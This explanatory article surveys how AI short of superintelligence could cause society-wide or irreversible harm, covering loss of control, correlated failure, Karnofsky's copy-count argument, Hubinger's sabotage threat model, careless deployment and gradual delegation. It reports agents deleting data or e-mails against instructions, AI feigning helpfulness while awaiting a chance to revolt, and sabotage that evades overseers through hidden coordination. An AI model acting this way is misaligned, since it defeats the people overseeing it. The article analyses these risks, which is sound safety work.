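# Large-scale harm from AI short of superintelligence, and whether it could be reversed

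## What the question asks and the terms it needs

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that performs tasks which would otherwise take human thought, such as holding a conversation, writing a program or reading a medical scan. Researchers have long asked whether it could cause a catastrophe, and many of their accounts assume a machine far cleverer than any person. Others argue that AI could harm a whole society, or take over decisions that people would want to make themselves, even if it is narrow, unreliable or only about as clever as a person.

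Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, make a strong form of the claim, that individuals and groups can lose control through AI behaviour "far below the level of superintelligence". Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, partly agree. They write that a system can occupy an important role without outdoing people at everything, and that errors in a widely shared model can turn up in many places. But this does not show that moderately capable AI could end humanity or disempower it for good. Anyone who claims that it could has to describe a path to some permanent loss and explain why neither the safeguards nor the survivors would prevent it. The dispute therefore concerns both the size of the harm and whether people could undo it.

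Much of the answer also depends on how terms are defined. *Superintelligence* means AI that far exceeds the best people in nearly every field, including strategy and research. Such a system would be a better lawyer, engineer, negotiator and scientist than anyone a firm could hire. *Limited AI* means any AI short of that. It may be strong in some tasks, but it is narrow, unreliable or roughly human-level overall. One example is a satnav that plans routes faster than any taxi driver but can send a car down a flooded lane.

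AI short of superintelligence is a wide category. In *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence*, Sotos (2021) uses the word "savant" for software that greatly exceeds people in only one or a few domains, which includes both a pocket calculator and a protein-folding predictor. Sotos argues that the danger depends mostly on what a system can act through. Even a brilliant intelligence harms nobody if it can't communicate or move anything. Stalin, whose brain was unremarkable, killed a million people in two years of peace through the Soviet security apparatus.

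### Ability and reliability come apart

Today's strongest systems are still limited AI, though they have surpassed experts in parts of mathematics. In 2026 AI systems contributed to computer-checked progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) starts from such achievements, then asks 18 models questions such as how many coffee mugs in a photograph have no steam rising from them.

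The benchmark has 544 questions in 136 families of four. Each family has one question and three close variants that change the names, the order of clauses or the layout. Every model answered every question six times. These answers give two measures: how often a single try succeeds, and how often a model would get all four questions in a family right four times each, for sixteen correct answers out of sixteen. The best five models scored 96% to 98% on a single try. On the sixteen-answer measure they averaged 85.8%, and the best of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4%. Models with similar single-try scores can differ much more in consistency. Claude Opus 5.5 trails GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on the first measure and by 29.4 points on the second.

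A model that is right 97% of the time, and whose errors fall at random, will get all sixteen of sixteen answers right only about 61% of the time (0.97^16). The leading models do better than that because their errors cluster. Across all the models, roughly half of the shortfall comes from questions that a model fails on every try, and half from questions that it sometimes gets right.

These rates do not carry over to ordinary work, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one model had already got wrong. Individual human raters got 90.8% of the original questions right, fewer than the best models get right on a single try. People did worst on mathematics and reasoning and best on pictures, whereas 73% of the models' wrong answers were errors of visual perception. A supervisor who expects a model to make the same mistakes as a person is therefore likely to check the wrong things.

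In one family of spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, and they hardly ever failed the other three. The models came from three competing companies. This result is relevant to scale as a small example of *correlated failure*, in which many systems fail together because they share a model, a supplier or a flaw. For example, the tills at two supermarkets and a pharmacy might stop working on the same morning because all three rent the same payment software.

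Errors do more harm when a system acts on its own. An *AI agent* is an AI model that takes actions with tools, such as running code or sending messages, over many steps. For example, an assistant that moves a dental appointment by opening the clinic's website, choosing a slot and e-mailing the patient's employer is an AI agent. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn that an agent's failure can do damage before anyone can intervene. They add that agents built on the same underlying model may fail together, though they found little evidence of this from systems in use. Kelly and colleagues tested single answers without tools, so their figures do not measure agents directly, but a long agent task also requires nearly every step to be right.

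### Two pathways: loss of control and robustness failure

*Loss of control* means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. It is *active* if the system works against them. For example, an e-mail assistant told to stop might change the account's password. It is *passive* if people stop overseeing the system. For example, a shopkeeper might approve automatic stock orders without reading them for so long that nobody in the shop can place an order anymore.

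Published definitions of loss of control differ in how severe the loss must be. The definition in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in full in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025), refers to people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Under the much stricter definition from Bengio and colleagues, AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining it is either extremely costly or impossible. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also requires that there be no clear path to regaining control, and it covers both passive and active loss of control.

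Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the research organisation Apollo Research, use a real case to show how much these definitions of loss of control differ. A coding system wiped a company's production database after being explicitly told to change nothing. This could count as loss of control under the European definition, but not under one that requires there to be no clear way to regain control, because people regained it easily.

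Chin and colleagues define control more broadly than any of these, as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. People can therefore lose control without any machine gaining it. For example, courts that receive more AI-generated fake evidence than they can sift have lost some control over justice, even though no AI runs the courts. This definition captures harms that the others miss, but it also makes the opening claim rather easy to prove. Chin and colleagues say that loss of control in this sense has existed for a long time.

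The claim is much harder to establish on the stricter definition. Bengio and colleagues judged in February 2026 that AI systems showed early signs of the relevant abilities, but not at levels that would enable loss of control. They made that judgement before AI agents breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. It seems better to leave recovery out of the definition and ask about it separately.

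Two more terms apply mainly to the active kind. A *rogue deployment* is a group of AI agents running without the knowledge or permission of the people responsible for them. A minor example is a trial agent that a former employee left running on the firm's account and that still answers customers. *Self-replication* means that an AI system copies itself to another computer and runs there, much as an email worm sends itself to everyone in an address book.

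A *robustness failure* occurs when a system that usually works fails in unusual conditions, under attack, or in many places at once. It doesn't require a struggle between people and the machine. For example, a car's lane-keeping system might work for years and then follow an old painted line into roadworks. Attacks on agents often take the form of prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions in a web page and an agent that reads the page follows them against its user's wishes.

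Either pathway can matter more where *displacement* has occurred, meaning that AI systems rather than people now determine what happens in some important domain. For example, if hiring software rejects most applicants before anyone reads their letters, the software determines who gets an interview. Some writers fear that displacement will spread gradually across the economy, culture and the state, a process they call gradual disempowerment.

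The pathways also combine. Suppose a chain of forty hospitals hands its medicine orders to an AI agent. The agent works well, and after a year the pharmacists approve its orders without reading them, which is passive loss of control. Then a manufacturer changes its labels from milligrams per vial to milligrams per millilitre. The agent misreads the new labels, which is a robustness failure, and all forty hospitals order the wrong strength in the same week. Attentive pharmacists would have caught the mistake and corrected it with a phone call.

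### Three tests of reversal and a scale of harm

A harm is *reversible* if people can stop the process, repair the damage and regain the power to decide. Any of these can fail separately. Card fraud is usually reversible because the bank can block the card, refund the money and issue a new card, and the customer can go back to choosing what to buy.

| Case | Stop the process? | Repair the damage? | Regain the power to decide? |
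|---|---|---|---|
| A program that mails copies of itself clogs an office's computers | Not while one copy survives | Yes, machine by machine | Yes, staff never lost it |
| An AI agent sends a user's private photograph to another company's tool | Yes | No, the copy is out | Yes |
| The hospitals' agent orders the wrong strength, and the staff who once ordered by hand have left | Yes, by switching it off | Partly: new stock arrives, but injured patients stay injured | Not until the hospitals hire or train replacements |

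Several authors draw parts of this distinction. Stix and colleagues compare interrupting a harm to stopping a row of dominoes in mid-fall, which leaves the fallen ones down. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, separates containing a system, removing the threat and recovering afterwards, and warns that lifting the containment before removing the threat returns the situation to where it began. The power to decide gets less attention, though people may lose it quickly. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians' ability to detect tumours without AI was 6% lower three months after AI support was introduced. Switching off the software would not by itself restore that ability.

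A displacement is *durable* if it persists even when people try to end it. For example, all the shopkeepers in a town might let one program manage their stock, then try to go back to ordering for themselves and find that wholesalers now accept orders only through the program.

Size is a separate matter. A rough scale of harm has five steps:

- **One organisation:** a firm loses its database.
- **One sector:** every pharmacy in a country is unable to dispense for several days.
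- **A country:** payments, power and hospitals fail together for weeks.
- **The world:** failures of that kind strike many countries at once, or people everywhere lose their say over the future.
- **Extinction:** nobody survives.

Harm to a whole society begins at the third step. Extinction is more than a larger version of the fourth step, because people live far apart and in very different circumstances. Sienicki and Sienicki insist that an argument that humanity would go extinct must explain why no one would adapt or survive. They name two other permanent outcomes, the irreversible collapse of civilisation and the permanent disempowerment of humanity. Both can leave people alive, and they belong on the fourth step.

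Their bookkeeping shows how size and reversal fit together. Let C be a civilisation-scale catastrophe that AI brings about, E any of the three permanent outcomes, and Q the chance of avoiding all three once C has happened. Then

P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E without C).

The identity contains no estimates, but it shows that a likely catastrophe may add little risk of permanent harm if Q is high. The last term covers the possibility that people could permanently lose their say without any single disaster.

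Stix and colleagues tried to quantify both severity and persistence. They found 40 loss-of-control scenarios in 130 works, of which only 12 were concrete enough for a cost estimate. They plotted these on both dimensions and classed events below about $1.4 billion, a threshold adapted from American emergency planning, as "deviations". But they used the same cost estimate for both axes, so their chart cannot show a harm that is huge and brief, or one that is modest and permanent. The distinction between severity and persistence matters most in those cases.

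### Where the idea comes from

People have long worried about machines escaping control. Gruetzemacher traces this worry to Samuel Butler's 1872 novel *Erewhon*, while Bengio and colleagues trace it to the computing pioneers Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener. Good's idea of an "intelligence explosion", in which a machine improves itself until it is far more intelligent than people, shaped much later work, including the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*.

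Gizmodo's *How Much Longer Before Our First AI Catastrophe?*, an article from the early 2010s, gave a popular account of the idea that AI might cause serious trouble before superintelligence. It described narrow AI that could knock out an electric grid or wreck an economy, mainly because of its speed, and called such a disaster "containable. But just barely." It predicted that the danger would arrive by the 2040s, if not sooner.

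Turchin and Denkenberger, in *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, turned the thought into a system. They sort catastrophes by the level of intelligence involved, and argue that different ones dominate at each level:

- **Narrow AI** may be superhuman in one domain and cannot improve itself. Its typical catastrophes are accidents in critical infrastructure, a wrong command to a robot army, and computer viruses clever enough to write convincing e-mails and adapt to many kinds of hardware.
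- **Young AI** is somewhat above human level, improves itself and must fight for its own survival. It might turn on its makers, or cause a disaster in order to escape them.
- **Mature AI** has already taken over the world, and the danger lies in its goals or in its breaking down.

The classification counts only extinction or the end of civilisation as a catastrophe. It leaves probabilities to later work, so it lists possibilities without giving evidence that any of them is likely. Its most useful suggestion is that methods for controlling a superintelligence would probably not work on narrow AI, which depends on people. Present systems do not fit the classification well. They are too general to be narrow in the old sense, but their abilities are uneven, and a model that can help with a famous theorem may still miscount mugs.

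Sotos went further and tried to show by calculation that superintelligence hardly matters. Suppose that N people are each able to end civilisation, and that each has a chance P of doing so in any year. The median time that civilisation lasts is then

ln 0.5 ÷ (N × ln(1 − P)).

With 3,000 molecular biologists, each with a one-in-a-million chance per year, the median is 231 years, and one more such actor, human or machine, shortens it by 28 days. That small effect depends on assuming that a machine's odds are like a biologist's. Sotos also considers a machine with a 5% chance per year, equivalent to about 50,000 extra people, and replies that so many dangerous people are a nearer and more likely prospect than such a machine. But adding those 50,000 people to the formula lowers the median to about 13 years.

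## Arguments that AI no smarter than people could overpower them

Turchin and Denkenberger listed possible catastrophes, while other writers have tried to explain how AI no smarter than people could overpower them. It might run in enormous numbers, work inside institutions that everyone depends on, or face defenders too careless to stop it.

### Winning by numbers

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, set out the argument from numbers in a 2022 essay, *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*. By defeat he means that people "could all be killed, enslaved or forcibly contained". The argument runs roughly as follows:

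1. An AI system can do any intellectual work that a person can do remotely from a computer.
2. Training such a system takes far more computing than running it, so whoever trains one can then run hundreds of millions of copies.
3. The copies earn money, rent more hardware and find ways to run more cheaply, until they rival humanity in numbers and resources.
4. They work together against people, and find somewhere to run where people cannot switch them off.
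5. Therefore they could defeat humanity, although no single copy is smarter than a person.

Karnofsky asks the reader to suppose that "for some weird reason" people keep building AI systems that coordinate to overthrow them, and he argues about what such systems could do if they tried. He does not argue here that AI would be hostile, and he leaves the reasons it might be to later essays.

*Set Sail For Fail?*, a critical essay on AI risk, complains that writers often assert that AI would win without giving much detail. Karnofsky at least offers a sum that a reader can check. He adapts both inputs from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who estimated how much computing it would take to train and run AI that could transform the world. He assumes that training takes 10^30 operations and that running one copy takes 10^14 operations a second. A year has about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds, so

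10^30 ÷ 10^14 = 10^16 seconds ≈ 317 million years.

The computation used to train the system could therefore run about 300 million copies of it for a year. That is more than a hundred times the size of the American armed forces, including reserves, and about 6% of the world's 5 billion people of working age. These comparisons understate the labour available, because the copies could run day and night. A full-time employee works about 2,000 of the year's 8,760 hours, so 300 million copies would work as many hours as 1.3 billion employees.

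Neither input is Cotra's central estimate. The running cost is a tenth of hers. The training figure is ten times the computing that she expected to be available in 2036, the approximate date that Karnofsky assumes. He chose the inputs to represent human-level AI arriving fairly soon, and he says that her central assumptions would give an even larger population. The result rises in proportion to the training figure and falls in proportion to the running cost:

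| Operations used in training | Operations per second to run one copy | Copies that the same computing could run for a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10^30 | 10^14 | 317 million |
| 10^30 | 10^15 | 32 million |
| 10^28 | 10^14 | 3.2 million |
| 10^27 | 10^14 | 317,000 |

The estimate of the computing power needed to run the AI is still reasonable for a large language model. Such a model performs roughly two operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each fragment of text it writes. A model that uses 500 billion parameters and writes 100 fragments a second therefore needs about 10^14 operations a second.

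The training figure is much further from current practice, since no company has trained a model with anything close to 10^30 operations. Performing that many in a year would take about 32 million chips, each sustaining 10^15 operations a second. If a model reached human level after 10^27 operations instead, the same calculation would give about 300,000 copies.

In an actual contest, the hardware available to run the copies matters more than the hardware used to train them. A million of those chips could run ten million copies at once, which would do 2.5 million years of work in three months. *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, a July 2025 interview from 80,000 Hours, gives a looser but consistent figure of "millions of person-years" from a few months of human-level AI. Ten million tireless experts would be formidable, but they would amount to 0.2% of the working-age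 population instead of 6%, so they would have to multiply a great deal before they could rival humanity.

Karnofsky expects the number of AI copies to grow rapidly, because the copies could earn money to buy hardware and research how to run more copies on it. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* rejects such "fast takeoff" scenarios, but as part of a general worldview, without replying point by point. Copies that can make AI much cheaper to run can probably make it smarter too, so rapid growth would soon change the question to whether people could be overpowered by AI smarter than they are.

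### Who the copies would work for

The computers would belong to people who bought the chips to earn money, so the spare capacity after a training run would go to whatever work paid best. *Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario*, a response to Karnofsky on the Effective Altruism Forum, questions whether commercial research would bring much immediate strategic advantage, whether anyone could manage hundreds of millions of new AI workers arriving within about a year, and whether most industries could use them. Its author still finds an AI takeover plausible and thinks the argument does not need so many copies.

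Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, questions how much of a person's power comes from their own intelligence. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk, the risk of extinction or a comparable permanent loss.) Grace compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average person in modern America. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the oceans. Bob's advantage comes from knowledge that other people have accumulated and from living in a society that lets him use it.

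An AI system would depend on society in the same way, and people could decide what to let it do. They might bar it from owning property, making contracts or holding office. If its owners collect everything it earns, it doesn't get richer by working.

Grace also points out that the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the help of John von Neumann, a famously brilliant mathematician. This is a good reason to doubt that one fairly clever machine could outdo a civilisation. It is a weaker objection to Karnofsky's scenario of 300 million AI copies, which is three thousand times the project's workforce. Grace accepts that many systems working together might achieve a great deal, and guesses that AI would be better than people at absorbing stored knowledge and at coordinating.

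The objection about ownership is harder to answer. Karnofsky replies that a large population of AIs would find human allies, money and property beyond the reach of a shutdown. He argues that if people instead allowed human-level AI on only a few computers, any system that got loose would find plenty of others to rent. He describes this situation with a phrase from the researcher Carl Shulman, "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". Karnofsky calls this part of the case necessarily speculative. It depends partly on whether AI can copy itself to other computers unaided, which experiments can test.

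A workforce of copies is also more prone to shared mistakes than a human workforce of the same size. Suppose eleven independent experts vote on whether a plan will work, and each has a 10% chance of being wrong. The majority will be wrong only about once in 3,400 votes. If eleven copies reason identically, they all make the same mistake, and the chance of error remains 10%. Real copies would fall in between, because they see different information and their answers vary by chance. But Kelly and colleagues found a shared blind spot even among models from competing companies. A defender who discovered a trick that fooled one copy might be able to use it on millions.

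Copies of one model might cooperate more easily than different models would, because each copy could predict what the others would do. In 2022 Karnofsky dismissed the hope that AI systems belonging to rival companies and governments would balance one another. He wrote that what mattered was how the total number and resources of AIs compared with those of people. That comparison makes sense only if AIs side with other AIs.

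80,000 Hours reports that by 2025 he saw the need for AIs at different companies to coordinate as one of the main obstacles to a takeover. He still thought that people would be in serious trouble if almost all AIs were trying to take over, even for different reasons. But he gave roughly even odds that things would go well despite reckless handling, an outcome he calls "success without dignity". In that future, early human-level systems have flaws but do not all seek power. People get useful safety research out of them, and the AIs of responsible companies help detect and stop the others.

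Large numbers of copies can therefore help either side. If nine million of the ten million copies work faithfully for people, those copies alone outnumber the other million nine to one. Grace argues that AI agents should be compared with people who have the latest AI to help them, and that the gap between the two may be small for large, important tasks.

Warning signs might not show whether the copies are hostile. Karnofsky compares the danger to a civil war, in which people mostly avoid hopeless attacks and wait for a chance to act together. He suggests that a hostile AI's best strategy might be to stay helpful and honest while people gave it more and more responsibility, which would leave safety researchers with almost no bad behaviour to study. Even after a successful revolt, the copies would need power stations and chip factories, so they might not be able to keep control.

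### Sabotage from inside an institution

An AI system that already works somewhere important may not need millions of allies. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, made this case in a personal capacity in *Catastrophic sabotage as a major threat model for human-level AI systems* (2024). He had in mind AI well beyond the models of that time, approximately human-level and able to transform the economy, but short of superintelligence. His argument has this structure:

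1. An AI developer or a government relies on a model for important work, such as testing whether other models are safe.
2. The model has acquired a goal that its makers did not intend, and pursues it consistently.
3. It can plan, understand its own situation, keep many copies to the same plan and avoid suspicion.
4. Its overseers mistake the signs of sabotage for ordinary errors.
5. Therefore it can corrupt the institution's decisions without being smarter than the staff.

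Hubinger describes two scenarios. In one, a model distorts a developer's safety research so that its successors inherit its unintended goal. In the other, a model used widely across the US government secretly works to benefit a rival country.

Neither scenario has limited AI conquering the world. Hubinger thinks most of the direct risk of a takeover comes from more intelligent models, but he expects the decisive mistake to come earlier, around when AI takes over most alignment research, the work of giving AI the goals its makers intend. The developer scenario therefore becomes global only if a much more capable system follows. The government scenario does not need such a successor, but the harm Hubinger describes is to one country's security. He thinks it would be much harder for a model to start a war, because it would probably have to manipulate leaders and public opinion in several countries.

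The argument depends heavily on what overseers notice. One commenter thought overseers were more likely to catch the model than it was to succeed on its first try. Suppose a plan requires fifty dishonest acts, and overseers have an independent 5% chance of recognising each one as deliberate. The chance that they miss all fifty is 0.95^50, or about 8%. If they dismiss nearly everything they find as a bug, and their chance of recognising each act falls to 0.5%, the chance that they miss all fifty rises to 0.995^50, or about 78%. Dishonest acts are therefore harder to recognise in an unreliable model than in a reliable one, because its overseers are used to mistakes.

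Another commenter proposed that oversight should make a model unlikely to do much sabotage before people see strong evidence that it is acting deliberately. Such evidence would be about 20 times as likely to appear if the model were acting deliberately as if it were not. One ambiguous bug that provided evidence this strong would raise an overseer's estimate of the chance of sabotage from 1% to about 17%, which would justify an investigation. A second, independent piece of evidence of the same strength would raise it to 80%, which might justify switching the model off.

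Hubinger believes that any single act of sabotage is probably recoverable if evidence of it emerges. He would accept some uses of a dangerous model if its owners were confident they could detect and prove sabotage, even if they weren't confident they could prevent it. This is persuasive for a rigged experiment, which researchers can rerun with a different model. It is less persuasive for his government scenario, in which secrets reach a foreign power. Officials could stop the leak and would keep the power to decide, but they could not undo the disclosure.

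Safeguards also limit how a company can use its own models. Hubinger suggests barring a model that could commit such sabotage from everyday internal work until its developer has made a positive case that this use is safe. A commenter doubted that any sensible company would give up a useful coding assistant, and preferred to treat the model like an outside contractor. Someone else wanted to treat it like a group of contractors with a 25% chance of all being foreign spies. A company could work with such contractors, but it would not let them inspect their own work.

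Hubinger's claim could be tested, at least in principle. He outlines a war game in which one copy of a model writes a plan for deceiving a simulated AI company. Other copies try to carry out the plan, communicating only if they can find a hidden way to do it, and an umpire decides whether they would have succeeded. Trials with human teams would set the difficulty so that most unprepared teams fail and at least some well-prepared ones win. He presents this as an ideal and does not expect anyone to be able to build it soon.

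### Whether such systems would seek power at all

Karnofsky supposes that AIs want to overthrow people, and Hubinger supposes that every copy of a model pursues the same unintended goal. Grace questions whether ordinary AI systems would have such goals.

Much of the worry about power-seeking rests on the idea of a utility maximiser, a system that always chooses the action that scores highest on one consistent measure of how good an outcome is. Such a system has a reason to acquire almost any resource, because almost any resource could raise its score a little. Grace gives the example of a thermostat, which ordinarily turns the heating up and down but, if it came close to maximising, might upgrade the house, pay for research and build a mining empire to keep the room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit.

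No physical system can fully maximise utility, because the calculations are intractable. Grace uses the term "pseudo-agent" for anything that pushes towards a goal without maximising, including people. A "weak pseudo-agent" behaves even less like a maximiser than a person does. For example, a cleaning robot might follow an enormous list of rules about what to do in each situation. It could tidy a house reliably without ever looking for new ways to make houses tidier, and it would have no reason to resist being sold.

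Customers may prefer weaker maximisers if strong ones do unwelcome things, just as employers often value staff who follow the rules over staff who advance the company's success in unforeseen ways. However, Grace expects customers to tolerate too much risk when other people bear the harm.

A common reply is that an agent with inconsistent preferences has an incentive to fix them, and so will gradually become more like a maximiser. Grace answers with the example of an agent that prefers apples to bananas, likes bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices its confusion about oranges and pears and decides to value them equally, but its preferences are still circular. Grace allows that self-correction may usually work better than this, but it does not guarantee progress.

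How far ahead an AI's goals extend also matters. Someone who cares only about winning their current timed chess game will not spend the afternoon raising money for better chess lessons. People rarely plan a hundred years ahead, so they may see little reason to train AI that does.

Grace wrote these points in August 2022 and presents them as gaps in an argument, some of which others may be able to fill. Grace suggested that people might mostly want systems like the text and image generators of the time, which turn an input into an output without trying to achieve anything. That looks less likely now that companies have built and sold many AI agents. But an agent can work hard on one assignment for a day without having any goals for the following week.

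That makes a large conspiracy less likely than one would expect from Karnofsky's numbers, since millions of copies working on separate short assignments share no goal. It offers much less protection against smaller harms. An agent might override a restriction just because it keeps the agent from finishing a task, and this is active loss of control even if the agent has no larger goal.

### Careless defenders

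The third argument puts more weight on human incompetence than on what AI wants. Ihor Kendiukhov makes it in a 2026 forum post, *The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios*. ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, but the systems he describes are only slightly above human level in the relevant fields. He complains that well-known takeover stories need a brilliant AI because their authors assume a fairly competent defence. He asks what moderately intelligent AI could do to a civilisation "that is demonstrably bad at responding to novel technological threats". In outline, he argues:

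1. Moderately capable AI pursues a recognisably bad goal, through channels that people can recognise as dangerous.
2. The people who notice have no power to stop it, while those with power are busy, unconvinced or profiting from it.
3. Nobody intervenes in time.
4. Therefore a catastrophe can follow without the AI having to outwit anyone.

Kendiukhov imagines a government ordering a developer to turn off its safety filters because they hurt competitiveness, and companies refusing a safety technique that adds 2% to costs. Karnofsky thought that AIs might win human allies through manipulation, threats or promises. Kendiukhov suspects that many people would volunteer because they found the project exciting or profitable, or believed in it.

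The programmer Matthew Honnibal uses the term "clownpocalypse" for disasters caused by careless deployment of AI rather than by its cunning. Lemmer-Webber (2026) expressed a similar worry in *The first AI agent worm is months away, if that*, after an attacker used a compromised software package to put an AI agent on about 4,000 people's computers. *Slopworld 2035* goes further and describes a scenario in which AI dumber than people ruins humanity with the help of hype, overconfidence and greed.

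Kendiukhov's evidence consists mainly of embarrassing episodes. At OpenAI, a programming mistake reversed the signal used to reward a model's good answers, so the model learned to produce the sexually explicit text that human raters had marked down. The team was asleep and noticed only after training had finished. At Meta, a director of alignment gave an AI agent access to her e-mail. It began deleting messages despite her attempts to stop it, and she had to run to her computer to halt it. Another agent at Meta posted inaccurate advice without approval, and an employee who followed the advice exposed sensitive data to colleagues for a short time.

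These cases show that even specialists can be careless, but not that carelessness leads to catastrophe, because people noticed each problem and the damage stayed small. Kendiukhov thinks stories with a highly capable AI may well be more realistic, and argues only that low-competence ones are likely enough to deserve attention.

Two AI industry insiders give further reason to think that the defences are weak. Amodei, the head of Anthropic, writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* that the opportunities of AI, not its risks, now drive many political decisions. Marcus (2026), in *We must recall open-ended AI agents with internet access from the market*, quotes David Robinson, who had recently left OpenAI. Robinson did not think that anyone in the industry was being safe enough, and said that it still operated too much like a start-up.

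A frightening near miss may, however, make institutions improve. One commenter on Kendiukhov's post hoped for an accident with severe damage that would make organisations much more careful. This hope is reasonable when an accident is visible and damaging, but less so when accidents are common and seem harmless. In September 2026 Marcus relayed a report of at least tens of thousands of AI agent incidents, most of them not known to have harmed anyone (*AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands*). Such a record might prompt reform, but it could equally lead people to ignore the next incident.

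A different reply is that incompetence can also help prevent disasters, because officials who blunder at random will sometimes delay or cancel a dangerous project by mistake. If a disaster requires five independent lapses, each with a 20% chance, all five will occur in only about one in 3,000 projects (0.2^5 = 0.00032). The risk from a single project is then small, but a thousand similar projects a year would together have a 27% annual chance of causing at least one disaster.

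The lapses may not be independent either. A company that is short of time may test too little, monitor too little and ignore a warning, all for the same reason. In several of Kendiukhov's examples, cost or competition repeatedly pushes people towards the riskier choice. His argument is much stronger if such pressures cause most mistakes than if most are accidents.

Incompetence could also limit the damage, because advanced AI depends on many complicated things working. Another commenter imagined bots that are good at hacking but bad at maintaining secure software. In this scenario, scams, faulty code and hidden backdoors make the internet almost unusable, people go back to paper, and factories mostly stop making chips. This would harm the whole world, but it would leave survivors and stop most AI development. The commenter thought that, without superintelligence, this kind of disaster was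 much more likely than one that killed everyone.

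## Arguments that people could hand control to unreliable AI

In Kendiukhov's argument, careless defenders face an AI that is pursuing a bad goal. People could also lose control to software that has no such goal, by giving it one job after another until they can no longer do the jobs themselves. This is called passive loss of control. Writers who worry about it disagree about how capable the software would have to be for this to happen.

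### How delegation becomes dependence

The general argument runs as follows:

1. Competition rewards delegation. A firm that lets software decide is faster and cheaper than one whose staff check everything, so the cautious firm loses business.
2. Oversight becomes a formality, because the software makes more decisions than the remaining staff can read.
3. The software gets better at whatever its owners measure, and this drifts away from what they want.
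4. Withdrawal grows costly. Experienced staff leave, and nobody trains for a job that a machine is about to take.

Suppose a benefits office decides 200,000 claims a year and has 120 caseworkers, who each work 1,600 hours a year. It buys an AI system that recommends an answer to every claim. In the first year, it recommends 4,000 wrong refusals. The caseworkers spend almost an hour on each file and catch 3,000 of them. If the system turns out to be useless, the manager can switch it off and lose very little.

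The ministry sees that the software could make claims cheaper to process, so it cuts the budget of any office that costs more than its neighbours. By the third year only twelve caseworkers remain. They have less than six minutes for each file and catch 400 of the 4,000 mistakes. Half of the people wrongly refused still appeal, so appeals rise, and the ministry makes keeping appeals low the office's main target. The supplier tunes the system to meet that target. People appeal less when a refusal letter is long and demands four more documents, so the letters get longer.

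| Year | Caseworkers | Minutes per claim | Wrong refusals | Appeals against them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 58 | 1,000 | 500 |
| 3 | 12 | 6 | 3,600 | 1,800 |
| 5 | 12 | 6 | 6,000 | 300 |

The office wrongly refuses six times as many people as it did in the first year, even though its record on appeals has never been better.

Repairing the harm gets harder first, in about the third year. The office can pay what it owes when it finds a mistake, but it cannot undo an eviction, and once people stop appealing it no longer knows whom to pay. Regaining the power to decide gets harder as the 108 former caseworkers find other jobs and the twelve who stayed get used to approving the recommendations on their screens.

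By the fifth year, even switching off the system is hard. About 3,850 claims arrive each week, and twelve people who each spend an hour per claim could decide about 385. Without the system, nine in ten claimants would be left waiting for money, so a manager who knows it works badly might still keep it running.

A government could recover from this by hiring and training new caseworkers, as long as people elsewhere still know how to do the work. The office is hypothetical, but Australia's Robodebt scheme used much simpler software to pursue welfare recipients for false debts.

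### From one office to the whole world

An argument that unreliable AI could lead to the loss of civilisation, and not just to a badly run office, has to include a reason why nobody would step in. The best-known versions differ in that reason and in the kind of AI they require.

In *What failure looks like*, Christiano (2019) attributes the problem to measurement. Trial and error can teach a machine to get Bob to vote for Alice, because Bob's vote is easy to observe. It is much harder to use trial and error to teach a machine to help Bob work out whether he *should* vote for Alice. As AI improves, society therefore gets much better at reducing reported crime, for example, than at reducing actual crime.

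For a while people notice the gap and correct the measures. Later the corrections become too complicated for people to work out, so they give that job to AI as well and judge the results by another measure. A country that slows down falls behind its rivals in wealth and military strength. People do get richer for some time, and sensible observers disagree about whether anything has gone wrong.

Christiano also describes a more violent ending. Some AI systems come to seek influence for its own sake and, like the hostile AI that Karnofsky imagined, behave well while they wait. Then a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack makes several automated systems fail, and their failures push other systems into conditions they weren't trained for. Once people can no longer recover, the influence-seeking systems have no reason to keep cooperating. In this scenario, passive loss of control comes first,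 and a robustness failure then makes it complete. Christiano adds that if people fix small failures promptly, they may never see a medium-sized one that might have persuaded them to act.

The AI in this account reasons better than people in pursuit of any goal they can measure, and by the end it is too sophisticated for them to remove. In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano imagined people delegating their work to 100 billion AI employees. They could not then reverse the change, because they would have no other way to get the work done and the AI system "could clearly stop you". Delegation on that scale might begin with limited AI, but it would come to involve more capable AI.

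In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch (2021) puts more weight on competition. In his story, software learns to do managers' jobs, and companies that refuse to use it fall behind. The automated companies begin to trade mostly with one another, until they form a "production web" that needs nothing from anyone outside it. Critch gives several versions of the story with the same ending, including one where engineers lose their jobs before managers do and one where banks automate instead of being bypassed by digital currencies.

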